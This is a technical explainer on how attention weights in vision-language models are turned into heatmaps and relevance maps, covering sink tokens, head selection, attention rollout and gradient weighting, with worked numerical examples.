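# Visualising attention in vision-language models and how explanations scale with the number of inputs

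## What attention between words and image parts is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and produces text or a choice among fixed answers. For example, given a photo of a kitchen table and the question "What colour is the banana?", it might return "yellow". To answer, the model has to connect the word "banana" with the right part of the photo. It does this through attention, an operation in which each part of the input gathers information from other parts, with numerical weights setting how much comes from each. Researchers can draw these weights as a heatmap over the photo, a table of coloured cells, or lines between words and objects, and they often present the drawing as an explanation of the answer. How well it explains the answer depends first on what the weights represent.

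### Tokens, queries, keys and weights

The model first splits its input into tokens. A text token is a word or part of one. If no word needs splitting, the banana question becomes six tokens, including the question mark. An image token represents part of the photo. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers.

The form of attention now in use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed the transformer, the type of network behind every model in this section, and tested it on translation. From each token's vector the network computes three more, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with matrices learned in training. The query belongs to the token that is gathering information. The network compares it with the key of every token on offer, and the better the two match, the larger the share. For a gathering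 token i and another token j, the attention weight is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product of query and key (multiply the entries pairwise and add them up), dₖ is the length of those vectors, and the sum below the line runs over all tokens that i may attend to. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Token i then receives the value vectors of all those tokens, each multiplied by its weight, added together. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the whole operation fits on one line:

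Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so vectors with more entries tend to give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax of such scores leaves almost no gradient for training.

Suppose the token "banana" could gather information from only three image tokens (the fruit, a mug and the table top), with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding ten to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because each weight depends only on how a score compares with the others. The weights must also sum to 1, even if nothing in the photo bears on the question. Some of the attention goes to sink tokens, which collect a lot of it whatever the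 question. A weight shows how much of a value vector went into the mix, but not what the vector contained.

A transformer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Each computation is called a head, and a layer is a set of heads followed by a small network that processes every token separately. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so from the second layer on, the token in the "banana" position already contains information from other tokens. VisualBERT, an early vision-language model (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), has 12 layers of 12 heads. This gives 144 separate attention weights from "banana" to the fruit, which can differ from one another.

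### Objects and patches

Many models from about 2019 to 2021 received the photo as a list of detected objects. In LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019), which was trained on image questions and captions, a separate object detector first draws boxes around things in the photo. Each box becomes one token, made from 2,048 numbers describing its appearance and from its corner coordinates. Tan and Bansal kept exactly 36 objects per image, however simple or crowded, so that all inputs had the same length and no computation went into padding. The text was also short. *X-LXMERT* (2020), which builds on the same architecture, cuts it at 20 tokens, including a marker at each end. Together, 36 objects and 20 text tokens make an input of at most 56 tokens.

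VisualBERT had no such fixed number. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photos. Li and colleagues used 144 regions per photo for this, or 288 per sentence. Accuracy was 64.8% with 9 regions per photo, 66.7% with 36 and 67.4% with 144. Using 16 times as many regions raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, which partly explains why a few dozen seemed enough at the time.

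Object tokens are convenient to display because each comes with an outline that a person recognises. But if the detector misses a banana in the image, the banana has no token, so the model's attention maps cannot show it.

Most current models skip the detector and cut the photo into a regular grid. Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 this way in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors, processes the photo as square patches at a resolution of 336 × 336 pixels. A small two-layer network then converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside the words. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports that the patches form a 24 × 24 grid, which gives 576 image tokens.

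In a patch model, the banana spans several tokens. If two tokens cover the banana from the example above and both score 2, each gets 0.40 of the attention. Together they get 0.80, more than the single object token did, but each looks paler on a heatmap. Comparing the brightest cell of an object model with the brightest cell of a patch model therefore means very little.

Newer open models use a larger grid for a larger photo. Qwen3-VL merges every 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one image token, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the count for a photo of 896 × 896 pixels as 784 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the preceding Qwen2.5-VL. The photo's content does not affect the count. *DyMU* (2025) notes that visual encoders at the time used as many tokens for a blank wall as for a market scene of the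 same size.

The number of tokens used for an ordinary phone photo of 4000 × 3000 pixels varies between models. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) checked the image limits of seven models against the token counts that the services reported. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured the counts in 26 models of the InternVL and Qwen families, and *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) lists the grid sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

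| Model | What one image token stands for | Image tokens for the photo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | a detected object | 36 | Tan and Bansal |
| LLaVA-1.5 | a patch of the photo at 336 × 336 | 576 | *Don't Ask the LLM* |
| Gemma 4 | a cell of a fixed grid | 64 to 1,089, by setting | *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | a cell of a grid shaped like the photo | 266 to 2,160, by setting | Vohra and Xu |
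| InternVL3.5 | part of a 448 × 448 tile | at most 3,328 (12 tiles and an overview) | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 × 28 pixels after shrinking | at most 4,784 | Vohra and Xu |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 × 32 pixels | 11,750 (125 × 94) | Vohra and Xu |

The question is still six tokens long.

### The four blocks of the attention matrix

The attention weights of one head form a square table that covers all the tokens, both words and image parts. Each row is for a token that gathers information, and each column is for a token it gathers from. The table has four blocks. In the word-to-word block, "banana" gathers from "colour". In the word-to-image block, which most heatmaps show, "banana" gathers from the fruit in the photo. In the image-to-word block, the fruit gathers from "banana", and in the image-to-image block, the fruit gathers from the bowl it lies in.

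Papers differ in how they name the direction of attention. When a word gathers information from objects, Tan and Bansal call it "language to vision". Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021), in *VisQA*, a tool for inspecting attention in a variant of LXMERT, call the same case "vision-to-language" because they follow the flow of information. In this report, the gathering token always comes first.

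VisualBERT has all four blocks in every head, and each row adds up to 1 across words and image together, so the image's share of a row can be small. Li and colleagues note that a head might give all image regions together only 10% of its weight and still put most of that 10% on the right region. Heatmap software commonly rescales rows to the image alone, which makes such a row look as concentrated as one that gives the image nine times the weight.

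LXMERT handles the blocks in separate attention steps, each with its own softmax. Some steps connect words only with words or objects only with objects, while others connect words with objects. In a word-to-object step, every word, even "the", must therefore distribute its full weight of 1 over the 36 objects. A weight of 0.3 on the fruit means less in LXMERT than in VisualBERT, where the fruit also competes with the words in the sentence.

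LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL pass their image tokens to a decoder, a transformer that writes text one token at a time. In a standard decoder, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. How much of each of the four blocks remains therefore depends on the order of the input. In models of the LLaVA type, the image tokens come before the text, according to *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

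| Block | VisualBERT | Decoder with the image before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Word to word | complete | earlier words only: "banana" to "colour", never the reverse |
| Word to image | complete | complete |
| Image to word | complete | empty |
| Image to image | complete | earlier image tokens only |

When this block is empty, no image token can gather from the question, so the image tokens pass through the decoder in the same way whether the question is about the banana or the mug. A map of image-to-image attention from such a model is identical for every question about that photo, so it cannot show why the model answered one question as it did. Similarly, the first four tokens of "What colour is the banana?" and "What colour is the mug?" have identical rows, because the word that differs comes after them. For this reason, Kang and colleagues read the row of the last text token, the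 only one in the prompt that can have gathered from the entire sentence.

Models differ in which tokens can attend to which, so it helps to check a model's mask before drawing its attention map. Under a one-way mask, where tokens can't attend to later ones, image tokens can still attend to text placed before the image, such as a general instruction. T5Gemma 2, one of the models in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), processes its image tokens in an encoder without this restriction.

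Some information also moves outside this matrix. The patches attend to one another in the vision encoder before the decoder receives anything, so the token for part of a table top may carry information about the fruit beside it. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model, and this transfer does not appear in the decoder's attention weights.

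### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a developer overlays the "banana" row on the kitchen photo and the yellow fruit is highlighted, most people would accept the map as an account of how the model reached "yellow". The map is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. Looking at it cannot establish its faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on.

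Jaunet and colleagues use the same fruit to show why. A model may learn to answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour, because that is right for a large majority of photos. One way to check is to repaint the fruit green and run the model again. If the answer is still "yellow", the heatmap was plausible without being faithful. The word did gather information from the fruit, as the weights showed, but the answer did not depend on the fruit's colour.

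Training data allow many such shortcuts. Tan and Bansal list a language-only baseline that receives the question without the photo. It scores 44.3% on a standard set of image questions, where LXMERT scores 72.5%. On the yes-or-no questions alone, the baseline scores 66.8%. Conversely, a map that highlights a patch of table next to the banana looks like a mistake, but it may be faithful if the vision encoder has carried the fruit's colour into that patch.

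Jaunet and colleagues built their tool on the working hypothesis that attention maps reveal whether a model is reasoning or exploiting a bias. This hypothesis concerns faithfulness, meaning whether a map shows what the model's answer depended on, and they formed it on a model with a few dozen objects and four heads per layer. Anyone who makes or judges an attention display today has to ask whether it is faithful and also whether a person can still read it when 36 objects have become 11,750 patches. A display can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

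## Reading an attention map out of a model

*Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 attention heads, so each token the model writes has 1,152 rows of attention weights. A heatmap has a single value for each point of the photo. To turn the rows into a heatmap, a developer chooses a row, combines or selects heads, keeps the image tokens, rescales their weights, arranges them in a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photo. Several of these steps discard information that a viewer cannot recover from the heatmap.

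The software also has to return the attention weights. The fastest attention routines never store the full table of weights, because it takes a lot of memory. *Visualising VLM attention*, a blog tutorial, runs both the language model and the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL with the slower "eager" routine, which returns the table. Commercial models offered through an online service generally do not expose their attention, so the procedure needs an open model.

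### From a row of weights to a heatmap

A[ℓ, h, t, j] is the attention weight that token t gives token j in head h of layer ℓ, and fixing t selects a row. For a question as a whole, the last token of the prompt is a sensible choice. For one word of the answer, it is easy to be off by one row, because a decoder takes each token as input and produces the next. In the answer "The fruit in the image is strawberry.", the row that led to "strawberry" is at the position of "is", and the row at "strawberry" led to the full stop. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, found high attention to the image in both rows with LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The later row can therefore give a convincing map of the strawberry even though the model had already generated the word.

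Gupta and colleagues also tested which rows matter. Four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families, had to name the fruit in a photo and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. They named the fruit correctly about 65% of the time. When the researchers blocked all attention to the image while the model produced the fruit's name, accuracy fell to between 15% and 37%. Blocking it during the opening words "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy. A map for the word "image" in that sentence would therefore show attention that was not needed to name the fruit correctly.

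The simplest way to combine heads is to average over all L layers and all H heads in each:

ā[j] = (1 / LH) Σℓ Σₕ A[ℓ, h, t, j]

When only some heads are selected, the sum covers those heads and is divided by their number. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) use a variant in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, a study of how models name objects that do not fit their surroundings. They average the heads within each layer, set the weight on the first token of the prompt to zero, rescale each row to sum to 1 again, and then average over layers.

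The order of averaging and rescaling affects the result. Suppose one head puts 0.50 of its weight on the image, all of it on a dog, and another puts 0.02 on the image, all of it on a wall. If the code averages the heads first and then rescales the image weights to sum to 1, the dog gets 96%. If it rescales each head first, the dog gets 50%, because both heads then count equally.

Next, the code keeps only the image tokens. It can find them by the number that marks their place in the input, which is 151655 in Qwen2.5-VL. Their sum is the image's attention mass, and dividing by it gives the renormalised weights:

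m = Σ ā[j] over all image tokens j

p[j] = ā[j] / m

These weights form a list, so each one has to be matched to its place in the photo. If the grid has n tokens per row, and tokens, rows and columns are all counted from 0, image token i belongs in row ⌊i / n⌋ and column i mod n. In LLaVA-1.5, where n is 24, token 100 belongs in row 4, column 4.

In models that merge patches, such as Qwen3-VL, the four encoder features merged into a token share one attention weight. To map the weights back onto the encoder's grid, the code copies each weight into all four cells, or gives each cell a quarter of it if the map should still sum to 1. Neither method recovers differences between the four cells.

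Tiling complicates the layout further. LLaVA-OneVision cuts the photo into a × b crops and adds a view of the whole. Merlo and colleagues give the total as (a × b + 1) × T tokens, where T is the number of tokens per view. At 27 × 27 tokens per view, a photo in four crops would need 3,645 tokens. Above a set limit, the model shrinks the grid of each crop. Each crop needs its own small map, placed where the crop came from. Every object appears twice, once in a crop and once in the overview. A crop token covers a smaller area than an overview token, so code that adds the two maps should first divide each weight by the number of pixels its token covers. Merlo and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the overview, so their maps omit attention to the crops.

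To enlarge the grid, the simplest rule gives each pixel the value of the cell it lies in. With P for the grid of weights and R for its number of rows,

M(x, y) = P[⌊y · R / height⌋, ⌊x · n / width⌋]

On the 336 × 336 photo that LLaVA-1.5 receives, each cell becomes a square of 14 × 14 pixels. Smooth interpolation looks better but suggests detail that the grid does not contain. If the model padded the photo with blank strips to make it square, those strips have to come off before the map goes over the original. The overlay then blends photo and colour:

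O = (1 − λ) · photo + λ · colour(M / max M)

Here λ sets how strongly the colours cover the photo. Dividing by the maximum gives every heatmap at least one spot at full intensity, however little attention the image received.

### How renormalising changes the result

Suppose a model describes a photo of a dog in a garden. The attention row that led to the word "dog" puts 0.88 of its weight on text and 0.12 on the image. Of this 0.12, a sink token in the sky gets 0.06, the tokens covering the dog get 0.03 in total, and the rest of the photo gets 0.03. Suppose also that 0.30 of the text's 0.88 falls on the first token of the prompt, about what Gupta and colleagues measured in one example. The dog's percentage depends on which total the code divides by.

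| Tokens included | Their total weight | The dog's share |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.00 | 3% |
| All tokens except the two sinks | 0.64 | 4.7% |
| Image tokens | 0.12 | 25% |
| Image tokens except the sink | 0.06 | 50% |

Most overlays show one of the last two. The sky is the brightest part of the photo when the sink is included, but the dog is likely to be the brightest when the sink is excluded. The model then appears to concentrate on the dog, although 88% of the attention went to text.

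Another word might give the image 0.90 of its weight, with 0.45 going to the sink, 0.225 to the dog and 0.225 elsewhere. If the weights have the same pattern within each part, the heatmap is identical to the first one, even though the dog received 7.5 times as much attention. A caption stating the image's share, 12% for the first word and 90% for the second, distinguishes the two maps. For several words side by side, a common colour scale without renormalisation also works, although the paler maps become hard to read.

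### Adding the image encoder's attention

An overlay places each weight where its image token sits, although the vision encoder may have moved content there from elsewhere in the photo. One variant therefore spreads each token's weight over the patches that the encoder connected with it:

M = Σⱼ p[j] · Vⱼ

Vⱼ is the grid of encoder attention for image token j. *Visualizing the attention of vision-language models* (zjysteven, 2024) describes VLM-Visualizer, an open-source tool that combines the two kinds of attention in this way for LLaVA-1.5. In the tool's example, the model reads the words "apple", "banana" and "cherry" from an image, and the map for each word is brighter around that word. Some unrelated areas stay bright in all three maps. The developer says many of the design choices are open to debate.

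Merlo and colleagues noticed the same thing in LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, where one set of image tokens drew attention in many different photos. Before multiplying, they corrected for this by averaging the heads in each encoder layer, subtracting the average table over the whole dataset and setting all negative values to zero. Vⱼ is column j of the resulting table, reshaped into a 27 × 27 grid. Using the column is questionable because the rows of their tables sum to 1, which means column j shows how much every patch gathered from patch j. Row j shows which patches j itself gathered from, and those are the ones that could have supplied its content.

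They used these maps to divide the attention inside the object's box by the attention in the rest of the photo. The ratio was higher when the model named the object correctly, and it peaked between layers 7 and 15. These are layers of the vision encoder, although they discuss the result as a finding about the decoder. The method averages attention across all layers of the language model into one weight per image token, so it cannot show which of those layers attend to the object.

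### Colouring the text and reporting shares

The 88% that went to text can have its own display. The usual one shows the prompt and the answer so far as running text and colours the background of each word by its weight. *Token Activation Map* (2025) draws activations instead of attention weights, but its layout suits both. It puts the photo and the words on the same colour scale and colours each token of a split word separately. The display leaves out the part of the answer after the explained token, since the model had not yet written it.

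A common scale still favours words over objects. A word usually occupies one or two tokens, while an object in the photo may occupy fifty, each with a small weight. Adding up the weights of a whole group C of tokens avoids this:

s(C) = Σ ā[j] over all tokens j in C

The groups might be the image, the user's text, the instruction, the answer so far and the markers that structure the prompt. If they cover every token, their shares of the attention sum to 1. Gupta and colleagues plot these shares for each token of the answer. In their fruit task, the image's share peaks at the fruit's name and the puzzle's share peaks at the numerical answer. The instruction's share rises at the start and again when the model moves from the fruit to the puzzle. The share of the answer so far grows throughout. VLM-Visualizer draws a similar curve, in which the image gets about 45% at the word "apple".

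A group's share of attention also depends on how many tokens it has. If an input had 576 image tokens and 40 others, a head that spread its weight evenly would give the image 94%, so a share of 12% is far below an even spread. With 36 object tokens in place of the 576 image tokens, the same 12% would be closer to an even spread. To make changes easier to see, Gupta and colleagues subtract each group's average share over all steps and all examples. The resulting curves show when attention to the image rises, but not how high it is.

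Attention shares can reveal a fault that an overlay hides. In another task from Gupta and colleagues, the model receives a photo and a caption that disagree about a spatial relation, such as whether a zebra faces towards the photographer or away, and has to state both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 50.7%. The shares showed that the LLaVA model attended mostly to the caption even while stating what was in the photo. When the researchers raised its attention to the photo or the caption about elevenfold, whichever it needed at that point in the answer, its score rose to 49.8%. Raising attention to the photo throughout the answer instead lowered the score to 8.6%, though a renormalised heatmap could have looked normal in all three conditions.

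### Sink tokens

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the maps for "knife" and "cup" highlight some of the same patches of a photo, though these patches are unrelated to either word. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain these patches as sink tokens in *See What You Are Told*. Between layers, the model represents each token by a vector of several thousand numbers. In sink tokens, a few of these numbers are extremely large, always at the same positions, which are 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The marker that opens the prompt has large values at the same positions, and it also acts as a sink in language models that take no images. The vision-language models seem to have inherited this behaviour from the language models they build on.

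This gives a test that does not depend on the attention weights. For a token's vector x and the set D of these positions, the sink value is

φ(x) = max over d in D of |x[d]| / √(average of x[i]² over all i)

*See What You Are Told* counts a token as a sink if φ is 20 or more, meaning one of these entries is at least twenty times the vector's typical size. In a scatter plot, image tokens with high attention weights fell into two clearly separate groups by φ value.

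To check whether the model used the sinks, the researchers stopped the text tokens from gathering information from them. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked an equal number of random image tokens instead. They also measured the length of the weighted vector that each image token sent to the text, which reflects both the token's content and its attention weight. Sinks contributed much less than other image tokens. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result for the first token of the prompt. Blocking it throughout the answer raised fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 64.8% to 67.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

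A token's location in the image is a poor guide to whether it is a sink. In one collection of photos, 90.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B lay in the background, but so did 82.9% of all image tokens. In a second collection, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A patch of sky that is bright on the attention map may be a sink, or it may hold information that the encoder moved there. The sink value can separate the two cases if the developer knows the positions for that model. These positions differ between language models, and *See What You Are Told* lists them only for models up to Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

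Without the positions, a developer can draw maps for two unrelated words and look for patches that are bright in both. Subtracting an average map, as Merlo and colleagues do for the encoder, does this for the whole photo at once and also removes any constant bias toward the image border. However, it can also remove real attention. If most photos in the dataset have their subject in the middle, the average map is bright there, and subtracting it weakens the real attention to a dog in the middle of a photo.

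### Layers with little attention to the image

The image's share also varies with depth, which an average over layers conceals. The share in a single layer is

m(ℓ) = (1 / H) Σₕ Σ A[ℓ, h, t, j] over all image tokens j

If m(ℓ) falls to 0.01 in a deep layer, renormalising multiplies every weight by 100 and turns small differences into a sharp-looking heatmap. Plotting m(ℓ) beside the maps shows where that happens. There is no agreed depth at which it starts. Gupta and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found limited consensus. Some studies place the matching of words to image parts in early layers and see it fade later, while others regard the middle layers as central. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports two separate stages in LLaVA models, with more general information passing between image and text first, in the lower layers. Maps from a low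 layer and a middle layer may therefore show different stages. Kang and colleagues leave out the first two layers when they search for useful heads.

A model can still use an image that receives only a small share of its attention. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that the tokens of a prompt such as "describe the image" store information about the image as a whole. Later tokens can get that information from the prompt tokens, which a map counts as attention to text. The blocking experiments in the fruit task suggest the same for the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues blocked only the direct link from the image to the token that produced the fruit's name, LLaVA-OneVision-7B was still right 33% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 47%. When they also blocked the tokens in between, accuracy fell to 15% and 29%. The two smaller models did not follow this pattern.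 Qwen2.5-VL-3B did about equally well under both conditions, and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B did worse with only the direct link blocked.

In PaliGemma, image and prompt tokens attend to each other, as *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention* explains, so the image tokens can take in information from the question. The same blog post finds that the text tokens of PaliGemma 2 attend rather little to the image.

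### Finding the heads that localise

Even without sinks, an average over all heads is often a poor map, because most heads give the image little weight and many of the others scatter their attention across it. Kang and colleagues found that the average map in LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, while a few heads reliably highlighted the object a phrase referred to. They call these localisation heads and select them with two criteria that do not use the object's true position.

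They start from the attention sum, the weight that the last text token gives to all image tokens together in one head:

S(ℓ, h) = Σ A[ℓ, h, t, j] over all image tokens j

They average each head's image share over 1,000 pairs of photo and phrase, sort the heads by that average, and set the cut-off where the curve bends most sharply. The cut-off for LLaVA-1.5-7B is 0.24, so a head like the one in the dog example, with an image share of 0.12, would be excluded.

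The other criterion is spatial entropy, which is low when the attention forms a single compact patch. The code marks every cell of the map that is above the map's average and groups marked cells that touch, including diagonally. If group Cᵢ contains a fraction P(Cᵢ) of the marked cells, then

E = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

The entropy is 0 when twelve marked cells form one group, and log 3 (about 1.1) when they form three groups of four.

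For each of the 1,000 pairs, Kang and colleagues take the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those above the cut-off. They count how often each head appears in these sets of ten and keep the three most frequent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 comes first and head 13 of the same layer second. To draw a box around the object, they blur the three maps slightly to reduce noise, add them and mark the high values. On a standard test, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The scores below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

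| How the heads were chosen | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Highest attention sum, same heads for every photo | 23.9% |
| Lowest spatial entropy, same heads for every photo | 31.3% |
| Both criteria, new heads for each photo | 67.4% |
| Both criteria, same heads for every photo | 87.2% |

Ferret-13B, which was trained specifically for this task, scores 89.5%. The gap between the last two rows of the table matters for anyone who picks heads by eye, because on a single photo a head may form a compact patch in the wrong place. Only testing heads on many photos separates these from the ones that follow the text. Using more than a few heads lowers the score. On the related task of outlining the object, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five, which helps explain why averaging all the heads fails.

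*See What You Are Told* selects heads differently. It drops heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention, then keeps those where enough of the image's attention falls outside the sinks. The minimum share is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the task. Moving attention from the sinks to the rest of the image in the selected heads raised accuracy on a test for hallucinated objects from 84.8% to 85.9%. When the researchers made the same change in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. Many heads evidently have little to do with processing the image, and their weights add noise to an averaged map.

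Maps from localisation heads can also help explain an error. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for the third banana from the right, it picked the wrong one, and the map from one head covered both the third and the fourth. However, where a model focuses is only loosely related to whether it answers correctly. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) shows that LLaVA-1.5 sometimes answers counting questions wrongly while focusing on the right region, and sometimes answers them correctly while focusing on an irrelevant one.

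The scores for boxes and outlines measure agreement with objects that people marked. Whether the model's output depends on a head is a separate question, and Gandikota and Bau addressed it with comic strips of six panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head gave to each panel. If B[k, j] is the attention to panel j when the question concerns panel k, a head's gaze score is

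g = (1/6) Σₖ B[k, k]

The researchers then forced the 100 highest-scoring heads to attend to a panel they had chosen. The answer described that panel in 83.1% of cases, against 16.7% by chance. With only five heads, the figure was 36%. Localisation heads also redirected the answer more often than chance, but less often than gaze heads. Other heads, picked at random, failed to redirect it. Depth does not explain the difference, because *Gaze Heads* (2026), the full paper, drew these random heads from layers 20 to 35, a range that includes the best gaze heads, in layers 20 to 28.

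However, Gandikota and Bau found no set of heads that could steer the answer to a comparable degree in the LLaVA family, where Kang and colleagues obtained some of their best boxes. A head can mark the right object without giving much control over what the model describes, at least with this kind of intervention. A clean map from LLaVA-1.5 is therefore weaker evidence about the answer than a map from the gaze heads of Qwen3-VL.

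The choice of heads also depends on the task used to find them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared the published ranking of gaze heads with the heads used at different steps of its own tasks. Of the 32 heads active when the model reads off the content of an image part, 23 were among the top 100 gaze heads. Of the 18 heads used at other steps, only 3 were in the top 100, or 6 when the researchers remeasured the gaze scores on their own images. A map made from the published heads therefore covers the reading step but leaves out most of the heads that determine which part of the image the model will read. If the caption names the heads and the task used to select them, viewers can judge how far the map applies to their question.

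## Combining layers and heads into one relevance map

From the second layer on, each token contains information from other tokens. A high weight on a patch in a deep layer may therefore reflect content from its neighbours, and averaging the weights over layers does not account for this mixing.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) compares attention weights with each word's effect on the output of a small text model. The model had six layers of eight heads, and Abnar and Zuidema trained it to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Then they compared these changes with the attention weights of the token whose final vector determines the answer, using rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no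 relation. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers two to five, and 0.29 in the last layer. Above the third layer the weights were almost uniform, although the model was right 96% of the time.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace each weight back to the input. It has to allow for the residual connection, which adds what a token gathers to the vector the token already had. If V holds the token vectors and A is the layer's attention table, averaged over heads, the output is roughly V + AV, or (A + I)V. Here I is the identity matrix, in which every token gives 1 to itself and 0 to the others. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

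Â(ℓ) = 0.5 A(ℓ) + 0.5 I

The rollout table R starts with the first layer and takes in one layer at a time:

R(1) = Â(1)

R(ℓ) = Â(ℓ) · R(ℓ − 1)

Take a word and two patches in a model with two layers. In layer 1, patch 1 gives 0.8 to patch 2 and 0.2 to itself, while the word and patch 2 attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the word gives 0.9 to patch 1 and 0.1 to patch 2. A heatmap of the last layer would show patch 1 as nine times as important. After averaging with the identity, patch 1 keeps 0.6 of itself in layer 1 and takes 0.4 from patch 2. The word's row in layer 2 becomes 0.5 for itself, 0.45 for patch 1 and 0.05 for patch 2. Multiplying gives

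patch 1: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27

patch 2: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23

The remaining 0.5 stays with the word, so patch 1 has 54% of the word's image relevance and patch 2 has 46%. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the multiplication as a sum over paths, where each path from input to output contributes the product of its weights. Patch 2 reaches the word by two paths, and the one through patch 1 contributes 0.18 of patch 2's total of 0.23.

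The result depends heavily on the equal split between a token's old vector and what it gathers. If the old vector's share is r instead of 0.5, patch 1 gets 0.18 + 0.72r of the image relevance, so patch 2 overtakes it once r falls below 0.44. The attention weights don't determine r, because they contain no information about the lengths of the two added vectors.

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from the word to each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, patch 1 and patch 2 can each receive 0.45. For patch 2, 0.40 of this comes through patch 1 and 0.05 comes directly.

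| How the two layers are combined | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer alone | 90% | 10% |
| Rollout | 54% | 46% |
| Rollout without the residual connection | 18% | 82% |
| Attention flow | 50% | 50% |

In the verb model, the rank correlation with the replacement test rose to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow in the last layer. Flow is hardly usable with patches, though, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Going from 56 tokens (36 objects and 20 text tokens) to 616 (576 patches and 40 text tokens) multiplies that time by about 14,600.

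Each cell of a rollout map estimates what share of a word's final vector came from a given input, assuming that attention weights are proportions of information. The method needs every layer's attention table but no gradients. It ignores the value vectors, so a sink token with a large weight counts in full even though it has little content.

Rollout has a more serious problem in decoders, where tokens attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema tested a model without this restriction and warned that in a decoder, both of their methods would favour the first tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so relevance that reaches it never leaves. Suppose every later token gives the first token 0.30 of its attention in each layer, or 0.15 after averaging with the identity. After 36 layers, all the other tokens together hold 0.85³⁶, or 0.3%, of the relevance. Renormalising the image part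 would then magnify it more than 300 times. Among the image tokens, relevance can likewise move only to earlier patches, which are usually higher in the photo, so a rollout map tends to drift towards the top. Abnar and Zuidema suggest normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

### Gradient-weighted relevance

Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer. If the last token's row leads to "yellow" with a probability of 0.6 and "green" with 0.3, there is only one map for both words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map specific to an answer by using gradients. The gradient of an attention weight is the rate at which the score of the chosen answer would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Multiplied by the weight itself, it estimates how much the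 weight added to the score. With ∇A for the table of gradients, ⊙ for multiplication cell by cell and ⁺ for setting negative values to zero, each layer contributes

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

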